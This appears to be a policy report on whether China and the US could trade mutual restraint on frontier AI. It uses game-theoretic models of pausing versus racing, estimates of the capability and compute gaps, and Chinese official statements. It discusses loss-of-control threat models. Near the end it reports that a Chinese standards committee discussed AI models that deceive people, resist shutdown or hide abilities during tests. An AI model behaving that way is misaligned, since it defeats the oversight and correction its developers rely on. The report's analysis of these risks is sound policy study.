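# Could China's restraint on AI be traded for a US slowdown?

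## What exactly would be traded?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The United States leads, and China is some months behind. Researchers who fear where this competition may lead have proposed mutual restraint, in which each state limits frontier development on condition that the other does too. Critics usually reply that neither government would agree, because holding back would give its rival an advantage.

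In one possible trade, China would limit its own AI development in exchange for a US slowdown. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, December 2025) argues that China would probably accept this trade if it were worried enough about superintelligence to sabotage American AI projects. The article examines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to a bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would be readier to negotiate if China were willing to limit its own development too.

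Delaney says little more than this about the argument. It takes up three sentences in a long list of reasons for and against, and he warns that he does not endorse every reason on the list. He also treats each country as a single decision-maker, which he thinks fits China fairly well but the United States less well, since private American companies make many of the key decisions about AI.

### What each side would give up

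The United States would give up part of its lead, or at least the chance to extend it, in exchange for China giving up its chance to catch up. How much each would lose depends on the form of the deal.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop advancing capability but continue safety research. Because both stop, the leader stays ahead by the same margin, and both save development costs and run a lower risk of catastrophe. The leader would give up more under a common ceiling, which holds both countries to the same limit however far apart they started. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a ceiling on the computation used in any training run, while leaving today's AI applications in use. It lists the loss of the US technological lead among the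 plan's drawbacks.

In return, the leader's researchers get time to work on making AI safe without a competitor overtaking them. The follower no longer faces the prospect of a rival that has superintelligence when it has none.

The United States could also slow down without a deal, but it would not gain much time. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into a US pause. Gan uses a longer figure of twelve months, which he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its judgment that the follower is six months behind. In his model, the follower's monthly progress is the sum of its own research and a fixed fraction of the gap between the two countries, which represents ideas spreading from the leader. For both judgments to hold in this model, the follower must initially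 get 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, and the follower slows. None of these numbers is a measurement, but the model shows why catching up could take longer than the original six-month lead and why the follower would still get there. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says that whoever pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and a place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

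In a slowdown under threat, by contrast, China warns that it will sabotage American AI projects, and the United States slows down to avoid the attack while China promises nothing. The United States would then be giving up its lead to a competitor that had not slowed down, which is the situation Delaney expected to end in escalation.

In a reciprocal slowdown, each country restrains itself in exchange for the other's restraint. China mainly offers the US a longer pause. If the US paused alone, it would have perhaps six to twelve months before it lost its lead. Chinese restraint would let the pause last as long as the deal does, though other countries would still be catching up. Scher and colleagues think that a pact the two powers couldn't enforce on the rest of the world would hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

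In Delaney's version, China offers to slow down if the United States does and threatens sabotage if it does not. China could make either the offer or the threat without the other.

### Two different fears

Either government's reasons for wanting this trade depend on what it expects from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Many of those who expect it soon think it would arrive through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the research even faster. Scher and colleagues think this process could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of the process may already be visible in the work that AI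 coding agents do for AI engineers.

A government might fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this a public cost, because an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens both rivals, whichever one built it. They also allow the cost to exceed anything a state could gain by winning, since the worst case is human extinction.

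A government might instead fear domination by a rival that did control its superintelligence. The rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other states could no longer resist it. An intelligence explosion makes this easier to imagine, because a lead of a few months could widen quickly once one country had automated its AI research. But Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts who think espionage would soon erode any advantage. If these arguments are right, governments have less reason to fear domination, but they should still be as worried about loss of control.

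Rendall and colleagues add war as a separate danger of racing. War is bad for both sides whichever fear they hold, so the risk of it gives both a reason to talk, but it doesn't determine what they would ask for.

The two fears lead to different requests. A state that fears loss of control wants everyone to stop, including itself. Parity would not reassure it, since two evenly matched countries racing toward a system that neither can control are both in danger. Such a state would also want the deal to bind third countries and to last until somebody had solved the safety problem.

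A state that fears domination may be content with parity. Delaney observes that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. A Chinese government that thought this way might accept a slow advance by both countries, or prefer access to American chips. It might even settle for a promise that the United States would leave it alone, or compensate it, if it complied, although Delaney doubts that any promise made beforehand would bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage. Any of these would address China's fear without requiring it to give up frontier development.

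This is a weak point in Delaney's argument. He infers China's willingness to hold back from its being "sufficiently worried about ASI [artificial superintelligence] being built". But the first premise of his case for sabotage is only that China expects to be disempowered if the United States builds ASI and no other country has anything comparable. He does mention that a misaligned superintelligence could disempower both countries, but the premise does not depend on this. A state could therefore sabotage American projects purely out of fear of American power, and see its own AI programme as another way to protect itself. Its willingness to attack would not show that it wanted to stop developing AI.

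A weaker form of the inference does hold. A follower that expects to lose the race may prefer a freeze to defeat, whatever it thinks about loss of control. Scher and colleagues make the related point that states may support a halt without being worried about misaligned AI. But such a follower wants the deal to stop the leader's advance, so its interest will fade if its own prospects improve.

### How far apart the two countries are

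By most estimates, the best Chinese models were four to nine months behind the best American ones in 2026. The lag had been similar in earlier years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that it had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older.

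Then in July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only the two newest American models, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, which was probably premature. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it fell well short of the US leaders on offensive cyber tasks in a joint British and American government evaluation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that its benchmark scores overstated its abilities. He put it at least four months behind, with six as his best guess, and added that months are "denser" than they used to be. When progress speeds up, a six-month lag represents a larger difference in capability.

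The gap may now be growing. In November 2026, the US government and American AI companies acted against three things Chinese developers had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies had used to train their own (Parekh, 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). Parekh expects the US lead to grow from three to six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Both forecasts were made within weeks of the new measures.

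China is much further behind in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) finds that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, based on the number of chips each company makes and the performance of each chip. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. The site has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and Cottier and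 Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Both gaps affect the terms of a deal. China's models are close enough to American ones that its restraint is worth something to Washington. Its shortage of compute gives it a reason to doubt that it can win, and gives the United States more time if a deal breaks down. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of twelve if it has as much compute as the leader.

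In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire argues that tighter export controls could extend the US lead in AI to eighteen or twenty-four months, and that Beijing would then probably see even modest limits on American AI as in its interest. He may be right about Beijing. But with a two-year lead, the United States could pause for a long time without China's agreement, so it would have less need to offer concessions to get it.

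### What would have to be true

The trade can happen only if China is willing, and McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, doubts that it is. He thinks Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind and will not accept meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up.

A trade also requires the United States to value what China offers. Chinese restraint protects American leaders from very little if they expect to reach superintelligence first and control it, but it could be worth a great deal if they doubt either of those things.

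Any threat has to help more than it harms. Sabotage, or the threat of it, might persuade Washington that China is serious, but it might also lead to retaliation, or Washington might take it for a bluff.

Finally, each side must be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. The danger is breakout, in which a state that had agreed to hold back resumes development, secretly or openly. Delaney notes that a government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying comes under pressure to defect first.

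If China offered restraint without threatening anyone, it would avoid the risks of making a threat. The deal would still depend on China being willing, the US being interested, and there being a way to detect cheating.

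## When would both states rather pause than race?

Mutual restraint can last only if each state would keep pausing once it was sure the other had paused. Whether a state would do so depends on what it expects to gain by racing alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard game for the case where each state would keep pausing and another for the case where each would race.

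### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. In this table, higher numbers are better, and each cell lists the American payoff first.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that if China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A bare promise to pause achieves little, because each country gains by breaking it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game of this kind between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both countries the highest economic growth,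 but if they play only once, they end up sabotaging each other.

The trust game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The only change from the first table is that racing alone brings 2 instead of 4.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country now prefers to pause if it is sure the other will, but it still races if it expects the other to race, since pausing alone is the worst outcome. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course on its own. With these payoffs, each should pause if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pause.

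In a prisoner's dilemma, negotiators would need penalties or rewards big enough to change the payoffs. In a trust game, they would instead need evidence that the other side is holding back, since a country with that evidence gains nothing by cheating.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, offers a rule for telling which game the states are in. It assigns a value of zero to the outcome where nobody builds superintelligence. A state that builds it alone either wins, or loses control and brings disaster on everyone. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma turns into a trust game once the risk of disaster passes 10 percent. The threshold rises to 50 percent if disaster is only as bad as winning is good.

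This rule does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. Advocates of racing often stress how terrible a Chinese victory would be. That is a good reason for the United States to race if China is racing, but it is no reason to race if China has stopped.

### Adding the choice not to race

In the first formal model of an AI race, teams could not choose to stop. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

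Armstrong and colleagues model a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities. If the leader is 0.1 ahead and each team considers a disaster as bad as the other team winning, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would benefit from taking more risk to overtake it. Halving the enmity between the teams doubles the leader's safety level to 0.2, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But their scale doesn't include disasters worse than an enemy's complete victory, and the prospect of such a disaster is the main reason a government might have for not racing at all.

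*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the beliefs of those who advocate racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. The paper argues that if they are right, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack before the project succeeded. A system that could overpower a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control. And the few people in charge of the system could escape democratic checks. Each state would therefore prefer that neither race, which makes the situation a trust game.

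In one example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. A government that cares only about survival goes ahead, because 20 is more than 10. But if a deal with inspections brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent, the same government would stop.

This is also why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for pausing alone. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other is pausing.

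Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends heavily on states wanting only to survive, which they assume for the sake of argument and do not defend. A government that also wanted the wealth and influence of winning would put a higher value on racing while the other paused, and if it thought the risk was small, it would again face a prisoner's dilemma. The danger to democracy might also be a weak reason for a one-party state to pause.

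Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out where one game turns into the other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk, and one of them is certain to reach AGI. The first to get there receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. At equal speeds each has an even chance. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Once either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for catastrophic risk. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

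(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in a trust game if the left side is smaller than c. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other does not. If winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country's chance falls to a quarter, the gain is 2. The countries stay in a prisoner's dilemma until the expected damage from haste exceeds 2. If the winner shared enough to raise second place from 2 to 6, the gain would fall to 1, and half as much fear would be enough for cooperation.

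The model by Abraham and colleagues treats the two countries as identical, so it can't show whether the leader or the follower would be harder to persuade to pause.

### How much fear would it take?

Roussel and colleagues, who argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, make the two countries unequal. One leads, the other follows, and each chooses whether to pause or race. The model has four variables:

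- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and resources, with 0 meaning parity.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of losing control (C) falls on both countries. A value of 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
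- Technological uncertainty (σ) determines how often the less capable country wins. When it is close to zero, the more capable country almost always does.

A country that pauses has a safety level (s) of 1. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing also makes it faster. If both countries choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is

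P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the speed that a country gains by racing against a paused rival enters through B = (1 − s)/σ. The leader will pause alongside a paused follower if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and the follower will pause alongside a paused leader if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

The product of the two terms after the square brackets is the share of a country's racing victories that it would not have won by pausing. The larger this share, the more the country must fear losing control before it will pause.

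Roussel and colleagues plot these thresholds as curves. The numbers below were calculated for this report using their formulas. In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning if both countries pause, and the follower has a 27 percent chance. Racing while the other paused would raise the leader's chance to 92 percent, or the follower's to 62 percent. So the leader will pause if C exceeds about 0.39, but the follower will pause only if C exceeds about 2.79.

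For both states to be barely willing to pause, the follower would have to be about seven times as afraid of losing control as the leader. The follower is less willing to pause in this model because racing more than doubles its chance of winning, while the leader would probably win anyway.

A second pair of formulas gives the level of fear at which a country would pause even though its rival was racing. For the leader this is

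C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

and the follower's version again has P in place of 1 − P. With the same values, the leader would pause against a racing follower only if C exceeded about 4.31.

The thresholds produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. In the example, both countries race when C is below 2.79 (Preemption). Between 2.79 and 4.31 (Trust), mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 4.31 (Safe Harmony), only mutual pausing is stable. The fourth world, Subversion, appears if the gap doubles to 0.2. The leader is then so likely to win that, once C exceeds 1.35, it pauses whatever the follower does. The follower takes advantage of this and races until C reaches 3.56.

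Even in the world of Trust, the two countries need very different amounts of reassurance. When C is 3, the leader should pause if there is at least a 17 percent chance that the follower is pausing, but the follower should pause only if it is at least 86 percent sure that the leader is. When C is 4, the follower needs to be only 49 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman's point about imperfect verification therefore holds only when both countries' fear is well above the level at which they would begin to cooperate.

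### What the leader could offer

A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier. Cutting W from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser gets 30 percent of what the winner gets, lowers the follower's threshold from 2.79 to about 1.65. The leader's threshold falls just below zero, so the leader would pause alongside the follower at any C. Under the formulas, the loser's share has to be at least 21 percent for the follower to pause if it puts C at 2, and at least 47 percent if it puts C at 1.

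W covers both the division of benefits and hostility between the countries, so less hostility helps in the same way. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. It likewise finds that when a follower faces a moderately hostile rival, the follower does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up with that rival.

Delaney doubts that a leader with a decisive advantage would keep a promise to share. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest an arrangement that partly avoids this problem, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries while the race is still open and the follower gives up the dangerous line of research in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. If the leader stops sharing, the follower can resume racing with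 what it has learned, so the leader has a continuing reason to comply, a protection that cash payments lack. Stafford and Trager also find that when being first is worth a great deal, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

### A pause that nobody wins

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one country still wins when both pause, because their chances of winning add up to 100 percent. A mutual pause is therefore a slower, perfectly safe race in which the leader keeps its 73 percent chance of winning. This isn't what most people mean by halting the development of superintelligence, and it is a poor offer to the follower.

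Suppose instead that a mutual pause preserves the status quo, and that a country that breaks the pause wins unless it loses control. Suppose too that both governments rate the status quo halfway between a safe defeat and a safe victory. Keeping to the pause is then worth 0.5 and breaking it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so each country will keep to it if C exceeds 2.33.

The follower is now slightly easier to satisfy, and the leader is much harder to satisfy. The leader may even prefer a mutual race to a mutual freeze, since it would probably win the race. In the example, it prefers the freeze only if C exceeds 0.81, and doubling its lead raises that threshold to 1.66. The follower prefers a mutual freeze to a mutual race at any C, but if C is below 2.33, it would still cheat given the chance.

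Which country is reluctant therefore depends on what the agreement stops. If it allows careful progress towards superintelligence, a follower that falls further behind becomes less willing to sign. If it stops progress altogether, a weaker follower has more to gain and a stronger leader has more to lose. McGuire's view that a longer American lead would make Beijing want limits makes sense for a real freeze, but the model by Roussel and colleagues implies that a longer lead would make Beijing less willing to accept them.

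The thresholds also depend on other assumptions. Each row of this table changes only one assumption in the original example. "Always" means the country would pause if its rival did, for any C of zero or more.

| What changes | Leader pauses if C exceeds | Follower pauses if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.39 | 2.79 |
| Winner's advantage falls to 0.7 | Always | 1.65 |
| Capability gap doubles to 0.2 | Always | 3.56 |
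| Uncertainty doubles to 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.19 |
| Risk from racing falls to 5 percent | 1.12 | 4.75 |
| Risk from racing rises to 30 percent | Always | 1.32 |
| A mutual pause has no winner | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The 15 percent risk is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in one large survey put at least a 10 percent chance on outcomes that severe. A government that accepted the 5 percent figure would have to fear the consequences much more before it paused. The model probably understates this effect, because it uses the same number for the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If a country could gain a lot of speed with very little extra risk, its threshold for pausing would be even higher.

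Roussel and colleagues also give both governments the same C. In practice each would act on its own estimate, and fear in only one government would not be enough for a mutual pause. They argue that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023, but much of their evidence is open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, and new safety institutes in Western and allied countries. In the original example, the leader was already willing to pause at a low level of fear, so more concern in the US, as the leader, would do little unless China's rose too. If a mutual pause has no winner, American concern matters just as much as Chinese concern.

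### One decision or many

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each country chooses once. Real governments could watch each other and change their minds, which can make cooperation easier or harder.

Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again in every round, earning ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Both can keep to the slower pace if it earns them more than a mutual race, AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and each can punish cheating by accelerating permanently. As AGI gets closer, the countries have less future income to protect, and the prize for being first matters more.

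In the simpler case, each country sticks to one policy until AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating would bring a country a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the slower pace must be worth at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating to keep the country from speeding up. If the chance is 50 percent, it must be worth at least 1 more per round. Governments that wait for proof that AGI is near may therefore find it harder to agree on a pause.

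In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the race as a continuous-time game in which each side may move first to pre-empt the other. Ordinary investment theory predicts that investors wait when uncertainty is high. Tan built the model to explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead, even though both acknowledge that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

Treating each country as a single actor also hides some of the pressure to race. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party may put the next election ahead of the country's long-term interest. Companies add to the pressure, since they would keep much of the profit from winning and suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more than two countries, and they leave for later work the possibility that the loser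 keeps building after the winner has finished.

### What the rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to that model. In their version, two countries have less reason to compete if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but each may cut safety sharply to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Whether this knowledge makes the race safer depends on decisiveness, which measures how reliably a small lead in performance turns into victory. In their main simulation, public knowledge was safer than secrecy at low decisiveness and more dangerous once decisiveness passed 6.

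Decisiveness is the inverse of the uncertainty variable that Roussel and colleagues use, so an uncertainty of 0.1 is a decisiveness of 10 and an uncertainty of 0.2 is a decisiveness of 5. Openness becomes dangerous in that simulation at a decisiveness between these two values. Lowering uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.1 also raises the follower's threshold for pausing from 1.19 to 2.79.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar change during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to speed it up. If AI progress becomes more predictable as the goal gets closer, states will probably find it easier to agree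 on a pause early.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give examples of how the gap and the available information interact. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, hoping that the United States would give up competing. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States could see that it was narrowly behind, and it launched its own satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that the model is right. But the AI race looks more like the Sputnik case, since the gap is a matter of months and outside testers measure it publicly.

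Inspections could therefore do some harm as well as good. A country in a trust game needs to know that its rival has stopped, but if it also learns that the rival is close behind, it has more reason to rush if the agreement fails. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about the size of the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain. An inspection would avoid this harm if it confirmed a halt without revealing how capable each side's systems were.

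Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's project affects overall safety, because each country gets less of the benefit from its own caution. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If a misaligned system built by the loser could still destroy everyone, then at high levels of risk each country would prefer to pause even if the other raced. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both countries are already racing and that the total risk is an average of the two projects' risks. In the comment's scenario, a second project adds to the danger, so a country can make itself safer by staying out.

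## Does China fear superintelligence enough to hold back?

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower may need to fear losing control of AI several times as much as the leader does before it will pause. The model treats that fear as a number, but the evidence for China's actual fear is what its leaders and the people around them say in public and what the country builds.

Only Xi Jinping can commit China to a slowdown, so his words carry more weight than the other speakers'. Statements by ministries show how the government wants to answer foreigners, those by regulators show which dangers they are preparing for, and those by scientists show which ideas reach officials.

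On 8 December 2026, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China agreed to a coordinated AI slowdown. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had said that the industry should not pause without a worldwide agreement that included China. According to the state-run *Global Times*, the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor refused. She spoke of preventing loss of control, getting the degree of regulation exactly right, and talks at the United Nations. Much of her answer came from a speech Xi had given in July.

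### Xi and the party

Xi gave that speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI must always remain under human control and called for early warning systems and better measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised that risk only for future technologies in general.

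Other specialists also noticed a change. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says in the same DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only as a formality. On 8 July, Xi told a meeting of scientists that AI was increasingly proving to be a "double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in his tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

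It is less clear what Xi thinks might go wrong. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control". Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems misbehaving, but says "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She sees no clear sign that China's leaders share the international AI safety community's worry about systems whose goals differ from their makers'.

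Most of the speech was about development. Xi first called on countries to seize a historic opportunity and encourage open-source AI, and he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with speed and stability. He did not mention superintelligence or slowing down. He also asked other countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI, which *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes as a longstanding Chinese complaint.

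Two days before the speech, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping. In *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), or "Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans", Wen worries that people will give up their judgment to algorithms, and that systems the public cannot understand or question will decide who gets information and opportunities. Wen's proposed remedies include new laws, ethics reviews and clearer duties for companies. Wen insists that this isn't opposition to technology, and argues that however complex AI becomes, it is still an extension of human intellect. A government that believed this would have good reason to regulate AI but little reason to stop building it. A *Qiushi* commentary doesn't settle policy, but it does show which views the party is willing to promote.

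The views of Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, may matter more for any decision about sabotage, since his ministry is China's main civilian intelligence agency. In April he published a long survey of threats to China in the same journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists "hegemonic coercion" and the technology contest between great powers among his six categories. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports his concern, in the same article, that military AI could change the balance of power. That is a fear of domination, but it doesn't depend on anyone building superintelligence.

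*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen addressed AI again in September and named six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime. AI could weaken the party's hold on power, for example by helping critics organise or putting many people out of work, without escaping its developers' control or giving the United States a decisive advantage. Beijing can respond with censorship, licensing and other domestic rules, so this danger gives China no particular reason to want an American slowdown.

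### The case that China is willing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers proposed the common ceiling on training described earlier, collected the most encouraging Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It begins with Xi's speech, then covers other senior officials. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to an obvious danger that everyone had ignored. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

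These statements come from people with authority, and several predate the 2026 American calls for a slowdown, so those weren't made in response. But the officials ask for rules, frameworks and international discussion. None offers to limit Chinese AI development, even if the United States does the same. Zhang wanted humans to have a stop button, which is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible.

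MIRI's quotation from Xi also omits his request that oversight be "precise and effective", which comes just before the line about loss of control. Mao repeated both ideas in December. Precise oversight suggests rules for particular dangers and could be an argument against a general slowdown.

### Regulators

The best evidence that part of the Chinese state fears loss of control comes from TC260, the committee that sets China's main standards for cybersecurity and AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in the committee's work about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In September 2026, according to MIRI, TC260 went further and wrote that AI was showing a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that the technology's speed and direction might exceed what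 humans could anticipate and control. The committee also discussed models that deceive people, resist being shut down, or hide their abilities during tests.

This is close to what American researchers worry about. TC260 also writes largely for Chinese companies and regulators, so it has less reason than a diplomat to choose its words for their effect abroad. But a standards body can recognise a danger and still lack the power to stop the research that creates it. Lu says China still places only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies build their products on. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Such rules might delay a product by weeks or months but still leave the company free to train its successor.

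Officials may also think the danger is far off. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted that AGI could escape human control. The think tank ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Lu says that while China's own models lagged, Chinese decision-makers saw existential risk as less imminent than some Western researchers did.

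This doubt is about timing, so it could fade quickly. If officials set the danger aside because they thought AGI was distant, faster progress should worry them more. TC260's passage on self-improvement suggests some of them have already begun to change their minds. People who agree with Wen that AI can never be more than a tool would be harder to persuade.

### What China refused in September

Chinese ministries reacted angrily when Amodei called in a September essay for the whole world to slow frontier development. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

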